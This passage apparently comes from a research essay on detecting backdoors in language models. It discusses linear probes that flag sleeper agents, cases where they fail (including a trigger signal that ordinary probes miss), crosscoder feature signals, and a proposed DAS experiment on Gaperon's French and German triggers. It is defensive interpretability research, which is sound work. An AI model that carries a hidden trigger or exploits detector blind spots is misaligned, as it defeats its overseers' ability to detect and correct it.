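Linear probes have a longer record on this problem. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues used them to detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, even though the probes' training data contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites this as a case where probing is useful without a causal claim, because the goal is only to detect the behaviour. A probe also takes far less compute than counterfactual simulation, since it needs one ordinary run of the model and no swaps.

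Probes can also fail. Johnston and colleagues adapted the 2024 method to their models and found it much less effective. Antoun and colleagues report that in Gaperon, the French trigger's signal passes through the middle layers in a subspace that ordinary language probes miss. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) explores another signal in a small sleeper agent with 33 million parameters. The model's features interacted more strongly at the trigger's tokens than at most others, even though the tool that extracted the features was trained without triggered text. Nobody has compared any of these detectors with partial abstraction on the same backdoor. A classifier that predicts an input's cell would first need triggered inputs in the graph.

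Gaperon would suit a test of partial abstraction because its triggers are public and fake triggers provide closely matched ordinary inputs. The variable T would have three values, none, French and German. The experimenter could train DAS to find a subspace for T at the trigger's last token. The base would be an English text about volcanoes with a fake trigger, and the source would be a text about football with the French trigger. If the subspace holds only T, the model should continue the text about volcanoes in French. If the model switches to football, the subspace also carries the topic. Copying the German value into a run with the French trigger should produce German, and copying the value from a fake trigger should restore the English continuation.
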